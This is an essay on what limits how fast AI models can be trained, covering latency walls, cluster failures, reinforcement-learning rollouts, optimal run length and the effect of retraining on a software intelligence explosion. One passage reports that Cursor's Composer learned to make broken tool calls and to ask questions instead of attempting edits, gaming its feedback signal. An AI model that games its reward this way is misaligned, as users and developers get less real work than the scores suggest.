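- The batch size is about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3 and grows with the sixth root of compute.
- The number of layers grows roughly with the 0.27th power of model size.
- Most communication can overlap with arithmetic, and GPUs never fail.

Several of these assumptions are optimistic, but the slow growth of the batch is deliberately cautious.

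For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, utilisation on H100s starts to fall for training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place the start of the fall where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The fall occurs because dividing the work into smaller pieces reduces the arithmetic faster than the communication. If a GPU holds a square piece of a matrix, halving the side of the square reduces the arithmetic to a quarter but the data to exchange only to a half. For a server with eight H100s and a standard network, the arithmetic and the exchange take equally long when the side is about 26,400 numbers. With smaller pieces, the chips spend time waiting for data.

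The simulator also tested better hardware:

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with a standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All GPUs linked as fast as those within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

Lower latency alone raises the limit fivefold, and faster links alone raise it twentyfold. Together they raise it about 2,500-fold, because with only one improvement, the other bottleneck soon sets the limit.

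### The latency wall and shorter deadlines

A company willing to waste hardware can go past the point where utilisation falls, but only up to what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the latency wall. In their model, each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each has to wait for the one before. They put the shortest possible time for a multiplication and the communication after it at 9 microseconds. The calculation for a model with 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens runs as follows:

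- One step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
- These steps process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters.
- At six operations per parameter and token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Adding GPUs cannot raise this limit. Llama 3 405B was far from it, since its steps took more than a thousand times as long as the minimum.

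The compute limit scales with the square of the time allowed. In half the time, a run can take only half as many steps, so it processes half as much data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model must also be half the size, so the compute falls to a quarter. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's closed-form result, the compute at which utilisation falls also scales with the square of the time. The table uses this scaling for both limits, with the batch size and the number of layers held fixed.

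| Time allowed | Largest efficient run (FLOP) | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 1 month | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 week | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The same rule gives the shortest time for a run of a given size. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could finish efficiently in about 4.6 days, and would hit the latency wall at about three hours. The 4.6-day run would need more than 300,000 H100s at the speed Meta achieved. These figures are rough, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their latency estimates could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, because errors in the inputs are also squared.

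So premise 2, that more or fewer chips can share a training computation without changing its result, has a second limit besides the critical batch size. Runs of the size that companies had carried out by 2024 were far from this limit, so training that took weeks or months could have taken days with enough chips.

### Larger batches and newer networks

The batch size matters most, because the latency wall rises with its square. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens is about 16 times the 4 million in the calculation, which would raise the wall about 250-fold if such a batch were still efficient. When Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' law for the critical batch size into the simulator, utilisation began to fall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. With a law from DeepSeek's 2024 work, in which the batch size grows even faster, it began to fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Both laws come from training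 runs many orders of magnitude smaller than these.

Other changes lower the latency wall. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens for each parameter it uses per token, 20 times the ratio assumed in the theoretical model. For the same compute, a higher ratio means fewer parameters and more training steps, and the latency wall falls in proportion to the ratio. Larger clusters also lower it because their delays are longer, as in Meta's network between buildings.

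Hardware makers have mainly improved bandwidth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed servers of eight GPUs in their main estimate, while Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks link 72. They also calculated that if H100 servers had a network 4.5 times as fast, which Nvidia already sold, latency would replace bandwidth as the main constraint and the efficient limit would rise to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI noted that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

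Money may run out first. At rental prices from September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Failures

The simulator leaves out breakdowns, which are common in large clusters. In synchronous training, one failed GPU can stop all the others.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused roughly 78% of these. Faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory were the most common causes. Software bugs caused 54 of the unexpected interruptions, and problems with network switches or cables caused 35.

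The run nevertheless spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. Software handled almost all of the interruptions, and staff had to do significant work on only three. After a failure, the GPUs reload the last saved state of the model and repeat the steps since then.

A slow chip can be harder to deal with than a broken one. Meta found that a single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others while appearing to work normally. Training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

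If each GPU in a cluster of 100,000 failed as often as in Llama 3's training, there would be an interruption about every 27 minutes. If each interruption took 17 minutes, more than half of the time would be lost. This is a rough estimate because failure rates differ between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time between failures of 7.9 hours for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs. By simple proportion, Llama 3's training would have been interrupted about every half hour, more often than it was.

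Detecting failures faster reduces the training time lost. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that detects a crashed network card in 30 seconds, while standard software takes about ten minutes. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the system kept 9,600 GPUs training productively for 97% of a three-month period.

Meta has also changed how training responds to a failure. Si and colleagues describe a version of all-reduce for groups of about 4,000 GPUs, where each group holds a complete copy of the model. If a machine fails, only its group stops. The other groups continue without its gradients, and the stopped group rejoins after a repair. This saves time but slightly changes the computation, because the batch is smaller while a group is missing.

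### Hiding communication or doing less of it

The most common remedy for slow communication is to run it at the same time as the arithmetic, as Goyal and colleagues did. With perfect overlap, a step takes as long as the slower of the two instead of their sum. This at most halves the time, which happens when both take equally long. If communication takes longer than the arithmetic, the chips still have to wait for it to finish.

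The overlap also slows computation, because standard communication software uses some of the GPU's cores. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) reports that a replacement designed to avoid this problem raised training speed by up to 5.28%. Meta's new software, which also keeps some transfers off the GPU's cores, shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

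A more radical remedy is to synchronise rarely, as in DiLoCo, which Min also tried. If groups of chips combine their changes only every 100 steps, the average traffic between groups falls 100-fold, and slow links between distant buildings matter much less. The time saved may be smaller than the drop in traffic suggests, because a run that already communicates while it computes spends less time waiting. *DES-LOC* (2025), which presents a related method, models training time as arithmetic time plus communication time, which doesn't account for this overlap.

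Synchronising less often can also make the model worse. Suppose two groups train a single parameter θ on different data. The first group's loss is ½(θ − 3)², and the second's is 4.5(θ − 5)². The sum of the losses is lowest at θ = 4.8. If the groups average their gradients at every step, θ approaches 4.8. If each group instead trains alone until it reaches its own minimum, they end at 3 and 5, which average to 4. Repeating the process gives 4 again.

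In practice, the groups draw on similar data and combine their results long before they reach separate minima, so the error should be much smaller. In Min's experiments, DiLoCo did better than ordinary large-batch training on a test of common sense, but it did not consistently reach a lower loss.

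## Reinforcement learning, where experience takes time to produce

The limits described so far apply to training on data that exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce much of the data itself. It attempts a task, and then a program or a person scores the attempt. Training changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, such as one of AlphaZero's practice games or a language model's attempt at a maths problem, is called a rollout.

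Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe this as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. Each update changes the model, so the old rollouts no longer show how it behaves and it has to make new ones. In the simplest version of the loop, one round takes

time per round = longest rollout + scoring + update + sending out the new parameters

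More chips can produce more rollouts at once, but each rollout still has to run through to its last action. The shortest possible training time therefore depends on how long a rollout takes and how many rounds must run in sequence.

### Thousands of simulations at once

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and changes to the program. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs computed the gradients, while other GPUs chose the moves and ordinary processors ran the games. The largest batches held 2.9 million timesteps of 0.13 seconds each, or about four and a half days of play, and the system processed a batch roughly every two seconds.

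OpenAI ran the games at half their normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many at once, producing more experience per hour.

A Dota game lasts about 45 minutes, and a long one could take two hours at half speed. If every update had waited for complete games by the latest version of the program, 180 days would have allowed only about 2,160 updates. Early in the project, OpenAI tried learning from complete games, but the data could be thousands of updates out of date by the time it arrived, and the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. So in the final system, each game sent its data in pieces of 256 timesteps, about once a minute.

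The network can learn from an unfinished game because it estimates how well the rest will go. Players also earned small rewards along the way, for example for collecting resources.

Extra hardware sped up training, but less than proportionally. In small early-training experiments, a batch eight times as large, with eight times the machines to fill and process it, reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast. The team did not tune the learning rate for each batch size, so better settings might have brought the speedup closer to proportional. McCandlish and colleagues measured a very high noise scale for this game, which also suggests that large batches should be useful.

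The ten months are a poor measure of how long it takes to learn Dota. OpenAI later trained a second program from scratch with the final settings. It used about a fifth of the original compute and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues say the second run took two months, although the dates they give for it are less than four weeks apart.

Robot simulations can be much faster. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. A single Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU both simulated 4,096 robots and trained the policy that controlled them. Training took 1,500 updates and less than 20 minutes, while earlier work on comparable robots had reported training times of 12 to 120 hours.

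Each robot contributed 24 timesteps of 0.02 seconds per update, or 12 minutes of simulated time over the whole run. Together the robots had 34 days of experience. Nearly all the gain came from simulating thousands of robots side by side, so the simulation did not need to run much faster than real time.

Rudin and colleagues also tested how far adding robots could shorten training, keeping the batch size fixed. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, then more slowly. Because the batch size was fixed, adding robots also meant that each contributed a shorter piece of experience. Learning suffered when these pieces were shorter than about 25 timesteps, or half a second, because the algorithm needs data on what follows an action.

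Premise 2, that more or fewer chips can share a training computation without changing its result, therefore holds about as well for fast simulators as for ImageNet. Larger batches bring diminishing returns, and a useful piece of experience has a minimum length. But that minimum was half a second for the walking robot and at most about a minute for Dota, so it doesn't rule out very short runs.

### Language models that write long answers

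A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. At 100 tokens a second, a 100,000-token rollout takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If training needs 1,000 successive updates, and each has to wait for a new rollout of this length, the rollouts alone take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, and scoring and updating add to that. Ten times as many chips could produce ten times as many rollouts in each round, but generating them would still take 11.6 days.

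*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and that its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run made 10,400 updates but only 650 rounds of rollouts, because DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches. Each round averaged about 18 minutes. If DeepSeek had generated new rollouts for every update and each round had taken just as long, the run would have lasted 132 days.

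DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and to 65,536 after that. If at least one rollout reached the limit in every round, the run included about 26 million tokens that had to be generated one after another. At 100 tokens a second, that takes three days. More chips might therefore have shortened the run from eight days to three, but not to a few hours.

Rollouts take up most of the time in many such runs. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which rollouts took 70% to over 90% of each round, and they measured 49% and 58% themselves on tasks with shorter answers. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50–80%. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

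Much of this time goes to waiting for a few very long rollouts. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes a case in which 99% of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 88. Models that use tools, such as coding agents, also have to wait for the tools to finish. *Heddle* (2026) measured a coding task in which the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median.

Stopping the slow rollouts early would save time, but Hu and colleagues warn that the longest ones often contain the reasoning most worth learning from. *TAILROLL* (2026) combines some early stopping with moving unfinished rollouts to less busy chips. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, this cut the time for a round from 3,135 seconds to 2,447.

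### Larger batches on the same chips

A larger batch can also speed up reinforcement learning when the hardware stays the same. A chip generating a single rollout spends much of its time loading the model's parameters from memory. If it generates many rollouts at once, each load serves all of them, so generating four times as many rollouts takes less than four times as long.

In the Tencent study *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. They generated eight rollouts for each maths problem, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and recorded how long the model took to reach about 77% accuracy on two competitions.

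| Problems per update | Updates | Rollouts used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.56 |
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.90 |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.54 |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.77 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.42 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.68 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.00 |

As the number of problems per update rose from 128 to 1,024, the chips produced rollouts faster and the model learned equally well from each one. Above 1,024, the model needed 60% more rollouts, which outweighed the gain in speed. With 256 problems per update, leaving the learning rate at its old value increased training time from 9.54 hours to 16.93.

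The times are only roughly comparable because the team tested accuracy at intervals. The recorded scores range from 76.7% to 79.6%. The run with 2,048 problems scored highest, so its time disadvantage may be smaller than the table suggests.

These results also show that the minimum time depends on the batch size. If each update has to wait for a rollout of 16,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second, 120 updates take at least 5.3 hours and 15 take at least 40 minutes. On fixed hardware, the eightfold reduction in updates saved 29% of the time, but a company with many more chips could save much more.

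The number of updates also depends on the algorithm. *Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses two trial updates to estimate where several more on the same rollouts would lead, then moves partway there and makes one real update. Models trained this way matched the standard methods' performance in fewer steps and less time.

### Learning from slightly old rollouts

In asynchronous training, some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the model. Neither group waits for the other to finish a round, but the model learns from rollouts that slightly older versions of the model generated. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most large-scale reinforcement learning for language models is still synchronous.

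Asynchronous training reduces both idle time and the minimum training time. In the example with 1,000-second rollouts, suppose the model may learn from rollouts that started up to eight updates ago. Eight updates can then happen during each rollout, or one every 125 seconds. The 1,000 updates take about 35 hours instead of 11.6 days, if older rollouts are as useful as new ones.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance and two universities, found that asynchronous training on six GPUs reduced the time per update from 97 seconds to 26, but the models learned less from each update. The table shows the models' best average accuracy on six mathematics tests within 300 updates.

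| Training method | Maths without tools | Maths with code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, with the stalest rollouts filtered out | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Many rollouts grew old in a queue because the system produced them faster than the model could learn from them. The filter shortens the queue and discards the rollouts that have waited longest or that the current model would be least likely to write. It raised the time per update to only about 28 seconds. On this evidence, most of the speed-up is possible without losing accuracy, although the experiments covered fairly small models and mathematics problems.

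OpenAI Five's training was even more sensitive to old data. Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed significantly when the data was about eight model versions old, a delay of a few minutes in a run of many months.

Old rollouts can also make training unstable. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how many updates passed before the chips generating rollouts received new parameters. Doubling this number roughly halved the highest stable learning rate. Above that rate, the model could improve for a while before its performance suddenly collapsed. A lower learning rate may require more updates, which would cancel some of the time saved. However, Song and colleagues deliberately left out the corrections that other systems use for old rollouts.

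Developers use several such corrections and limits. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that discards any rollout more than one update old and weights each remaining token according to how likely the current model is to write it. Hu and colleagues keep several versions of the model running so that each long rollout can finish under the version that started it. This made training up to 2.12 times as fast overall without worsening the final result. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI replaced the model's parameters partway through a rollout and let the new version continue the text.

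For language models, premise 2 holds until a round takes about as long as its longest rollout. After that, more chips save time only if the model can learn from larger batches or older rollouts.

### Feedback from the outside world

Some feedback comes from machines, people or experiments that don't speed up when a company buys chips. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a real four-legged robot called Minitaur. Long trial and error can damage a physical robot, so they designed an algorithm that needs only a modest number of trials.

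Learning from users has a similar delay. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. The company releases a version, collects billions of tokens of interactions, updates the model, tests it and releases the next version. This cycle takes about five hours. For an earlier model that suggests short edits, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

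The table compares the time that 1,000 successive rounds would take at these and other speeds. The four-week project is hypothetical.

| Source of experience | Time per round | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking robots | under 0.8 seconds | under 14 minutes |
| Dota, pieces of games | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Language model, 100,000 tokens at 100 per second | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
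| Dota, whole games at half speed | up to 2 hours | up to 83 days |
| Composer, reactions of users | 5 hours | 208 days |
| Project that takes four weeks | 4 weeks | 77 years |

Running more copies of a model in parallel shortens training only up to a point. Suppose a model needs experience from 100,000 four-week projects. With 1,000 copies, that takes 100 rounds, or 7.7 years. With 100,000 copies it takes four weeks, but all the experience comes from the first version of the model, so the model never tries out what it has learned or corrects its new mistakes.

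The difficulty comes from the length of an episode rather than from running it in the physical world. The walking robots needed 34 days of experience in total, but in pieces of half a second, so 4,096 real robots could in principle have collected it in 12 minutes, plus the time for updates and for resetting robots that fell.

### Are the hours then a property of the task?

One objection to the argument against training hours is that if a model can learn a skill only from a series of four-week projects, training time does not depend on the number of chips once there are enough to run the copies. Premise 3, that wall-clock time varies with the number of chips, then fails. Premise 2 is of little help, because dividing a computation among chips does not shorten the wait for a project to finish.

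This objection is right about tasks that really do require such a series. For them, the task and the learning method together set a minimum time, much as the builders in the earlier example have to let the concrete harden. But the objection depends on the model having to learn from complete, real episodes, one after another, and there are several ways to avoid this.

Simulation replaces the slow process with a fast one. Rudin and colleagues trained a model in simulation and then ran it on a real robot, which could climb and descend stairs. To prepare the model for differences between simulation and reality, they varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robots at random. But the real robot's map of the terrain was still worse than the simulated one, and they had to limit the robot's speed.

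Jackson and colleagues say that the person using Composer is much harder to simulate than the computer Composer works on. Nobody can reliably simulate an unknown chemical reaction or a market without first collecting real data, which also takes time.

Another option is to train on shorter tasks or on early signs of success. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, long before anyone knows whether the software project will succeed. These substitutes can teach the wrong behavior. Cursor originally left failed tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor was able to correct both problems only because the failures showed up quickly.

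Learning from partial results worked for OpenAI Five. It learned from segments of play about half a minute long, yet it improved when training took account of rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. Learning this way requires a good estimate of how the current situation will turn out, which the network could learn from a huge number of Dota games. There are far fewer records of how month-long research projects develop, and many of those records leave out the failures.

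Faster token generation shortens the part of an episode in which the model is writing. One way to do this is speculative decoding, in which a method that takes little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them all at once. *SRT* bases the guesses on the model's earlier answers to the same question, which are often similar. The rate of 100 tokens a second in the worked example is therefore not a fixed limit. But if a task takes eight hours of writing and two hours of laboratory work, writing ten times as fast reduces the total from 10 hours to 2.8, most of which is laboratory work.

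Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and programming with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, where checking is "weak or delayed". This fits the idea that slow feedback holds back training, but the abstract doesn't separate slow feedback from unreliable feedback. If the main problem is that nobody can tell a good research plan from a bad one, faster feedback would not help much.

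## Why the largest runs last months and how that affects the pace of AI progress

Pretraining uses text that exists before the run begins, so it doesn't have to wait for slow feedback. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the largest known runs of 2024 could have finished in days with enough chips. They took weeks or months because companies have limited numbers of chips and usually prefer a larger run to a shorter one.

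### What a faster run costs

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and wants to train four models. Each model needs the work of 100,000 chips for one month. The company can train all four at once, or train them one at a time on the whole cluster. The table shows when each model is finished, in months.

| Arrangement | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, 25,000 chips each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
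| One after another, perfect scaling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One after another, 80% scaling efficiency | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |

With the whole cluster, the first model is ready about three months earlier, but the company doesn't finish the set any sooner. If some efficiency is lost, it finishes a month later. A reader would learn little about how quickly this company produces models from a headline about one trained in five weeks.

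Scarce hardware alone doesn't explain long runs, because training models one at a time on all the hardware finishes most of them earlier than training them side by side. But much of a real company's other work can't wait until a training run ends. Customers use the existing models all day, and researchers need trial runs to settle the design of the next large model.

Companies also use extra chips to train larger models, which fits Gustafson's argument about bigger computers. On a fixed number of chips, a three-month run does three times as much arithmetic as a one-month run and can usually produce a better model. Companies therefore have a reason to train for longer, up to a point.

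### When a later start would do better

Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI worked out when this makes a longer run a bad investment. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who buys chips at time S, starts training at once and stops at a deadline T. Starting later gets the developer better chips for the same money but leaves fewer months of computing.

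If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, from H₀ at time zero, then the arithmetic per dollar by the deadline is

F = H₀ · e^(gS) · (T − S)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best run length, T − S, is 1/g.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 for chips, an improvement of about 32% a year, which gives a best length of 3.6 years. Algorithms were also improving, at a rate of 0.541, and a developer may have to keep the training recipe it started with. Including that rate shortens the best length to 1.2 years. Budgets were growing too, at a rate of 1.03, so a developer that waits has more to spend. With all three rates, the best length is 6.5 months.

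The 6.5-month figure applies to a developer that can't add chips once a run has begun. A developer that can add them doesn't need to wait for a larger budget, because it can spend new money on chips for the run already under way. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a result for this case: 10.2 months, with all three kinds of growth.

Epoch AI has also updated the simpler version, which covers only chips and algorithms. It now estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, up from about 1.7 times in the 2022 calculation, and that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold each year. The two continuous rates, ln 3 and ln 1.35, add up to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 1/1.40, or 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

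For example, suppose two companies have the same budget and deadline. One starts training 24 months before the deadline and the other 8.6 months before. The late starter gets 1.47 times as much computing power for its money and uses algorithms that are 4.1 times as efficient, so it does about as much effective training in one month as the other company does in six. By the deadline, it has done more than twice as much effective training in about a third of the time.

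The next table applies the same calculation to other lengths. Effective compute means compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

| Length of run | Effective compute by the deadline, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |

The theory gives a strong reason to avoid two-year runs but little reason to prefer any exact length, since any length from six months to a year comes within 6% of the best result. Sevilla and colleagues expect real runs to be on the short side because progress is hard to predict, which makes it risky to tie up money in one long project, and because bugs sometimes force developers to throw away half-finished runs.

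### Training times since 2020

Epoch AI collected the training times of 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Training time grew about 1.4-fold per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If that trend continues, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

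Projecting the trend back from May 2027 gives a typical run length of about 3.3 months in mid-2024, which fits Epoch AI's figure of roughly 90 days for Llama 3. By December 2026, the largest runs would last about seven and a half months. That figure is an extrapolation, and public records often omit training times.

Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The share may be somewhat lower, because Sevilla and colleagues used a compute growth rate of about 3.7-fold per year, and a 1.4-fold yearly increase in duration accounts for only a quarter of that on a logarithmic scale. If training times stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 2.6-fold per year instead of 3.7-fold. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several of them.

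Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit. If algorithms improved sixfold per year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the longest worthwhile run would be 5.7 months. There are signs that progress has sped up. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses an OpenAI graph in which the loss of the company's pretrained models improved much faster over the past year or so than before. If better algorithms caused much of that improvement, the longest worthwhile run may already be well below 8.6 months, and training times could stop growing before 2027.

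### Do developers plan this way?

Developers do not seem to choose the length of a run by this calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that came out of a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, tested the theory on 95 training runs. The longest, in 2019, took six months and exceeded only the strictest theoretical limit, which was 5.4 months at the time.

But the theory fitted developers' behaviour badly. If they were delaying runs to get better chips, they should have been using recent ones. The average run used a GPU that was about two and a half years out of date and gave roughly half as much computing power per dollar as the best available. The theory also implies that longer runs use worse chips, but there was almost no sign of this. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, said that progress in hardware and software was too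 hard to predict for this kind of planning.

Another objection is that chips still have value after a run ends. The theory assumes that one run must cover their whole purchase price, but a company can later use the chips for something else or rent them out. The run then costs only the chip-hours it uses, so a short run on many chips costs about as much as a long run on few. Sevilla and colleagues accept this for developers that rent a small part of the available capacity, who have a strong incentive to wait until just before the deadline and then train briefly on far more GPUs. For the largest runs, there may not be enough chips to rent, and the limits on parallel training also make this approach harder.

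In a reply at the top of the post, Epoch AI says that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. Epoch AI still defends a limit of about a year. I think the evidence supports this view. The theory gives a plausible upper limit, but below it the length of a run is largely a business decision. A company that trains for three months could usually have trained a smaller model in one month, or the same model in less time on more chips.

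### When training time sets the pace

Training time can affect how fast AI improves even if that time depends on business decisions and hardware. The debate about AlphaGo Zero was really about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability, and the speed of takeoff is measured in calendar time. If a company has to train each AI system before that system can help build the next, every cycle includes training time.

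Tom Davidson examined this problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do all AI research, and their improvements to algorithms make further improvements come faster and faster. Davidson put the training time of the best models at about three months and the time between major releases at one to two years.

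Training time affects the pace of AI progress most when the rest of the development cycle is fast. Suppose a cycle takes 12 months, with nine months of research followed by three months of training. Making the training ten times as fast shortens the cycle only to 9.3 months. But if AI makes the research ten times as fast and training still takes three months, the cycle lasts 3.9 months, and training accounts for about three quarters of it.

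Davidson first used a simple theory, measuring acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Davidson's central estimate is five, though the true number could be as low as two or above ten. These five doublings speed up only the research. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve the time it takes to train a model.

It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten the run. Normally, a company uses better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same compute. It could instead train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips. So the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five. Starting from a 90-day run, the trade looks like this:

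| Software doublings so far | Total gain in efficiency | Part used for better models | Part used for shorter runs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 90 days |
| 6 | 64× | 32× | 2× | 45 days |
| 12 | 4,096× | 1,024× | 4× | 22.5 days |
| 18 | 262,144× | 32,768× | 8× | 11 days |

According to this theory, progress still accelerates despite retraining, but the acceleration takes only about 20% longer. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace of research would otherwise double after one software doubling, with retraining it would take two.

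The sixth doubling saves time only if training can be parallelised enough. Davidson warns that if it can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more. Whether halving the arithmetic also halves the time depends on where the saving comes from. If a better algorithm needs half as many steps, the run is twice as fast on the same chips. If it needs the same number of steps but uses a smaller model or batch, each chip does less work per step and communication takes up a larger share of the time, so the total time falls by less than half.

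Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency wall gives a rough idea of how far runs could be shortened. The wall falls with the square of the training time. If a 100-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP had its compute and time repeatedly halved together, it would reach the wall after about eight halvings, at a length of some ten hours, which leaves plenty of room for shorter runs. But if the wall is a hundred times lower, which their warning about errors allows, the run would reach it after little more than one halving.

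### From 5 months to 16

Davidson also built a toy model in which retraining causes a much longer delay. In the model, a company has just used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can take over its AI research. It then splits the same computing power equally between looking for better algorithms and further training. At the start, software efficiency would double in about 35 days if the AI researchers did not improve. Davidson describes this as roughly ten times as fast as progress in 2025.

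A new algorithm improves only the training that comes after it, so the training already done in the first 100 days slows the AI's progress for a while. After 60 more days, its total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold. In the comparison version, every improvement takes effect immediately, as a better prompt or a way to run the model more efficiently might.

The table shows how long each version takes to reach the point where modelled capability goes to infinity. In reality, some other limit would come first.

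| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 (default) | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

With the default values, an intelligence explosion that would take 5 months without retraining takes 16 months if the first training run took 100 days, and 10 months if it took 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs have already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large.

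The explosion takes about three times as long in the toy model but only 20% longer in the simple theory, because the theory assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs in the preceding years as research speeds up. In the toy model, research suddenly becomes ten times as fast while runs still take 100 days.

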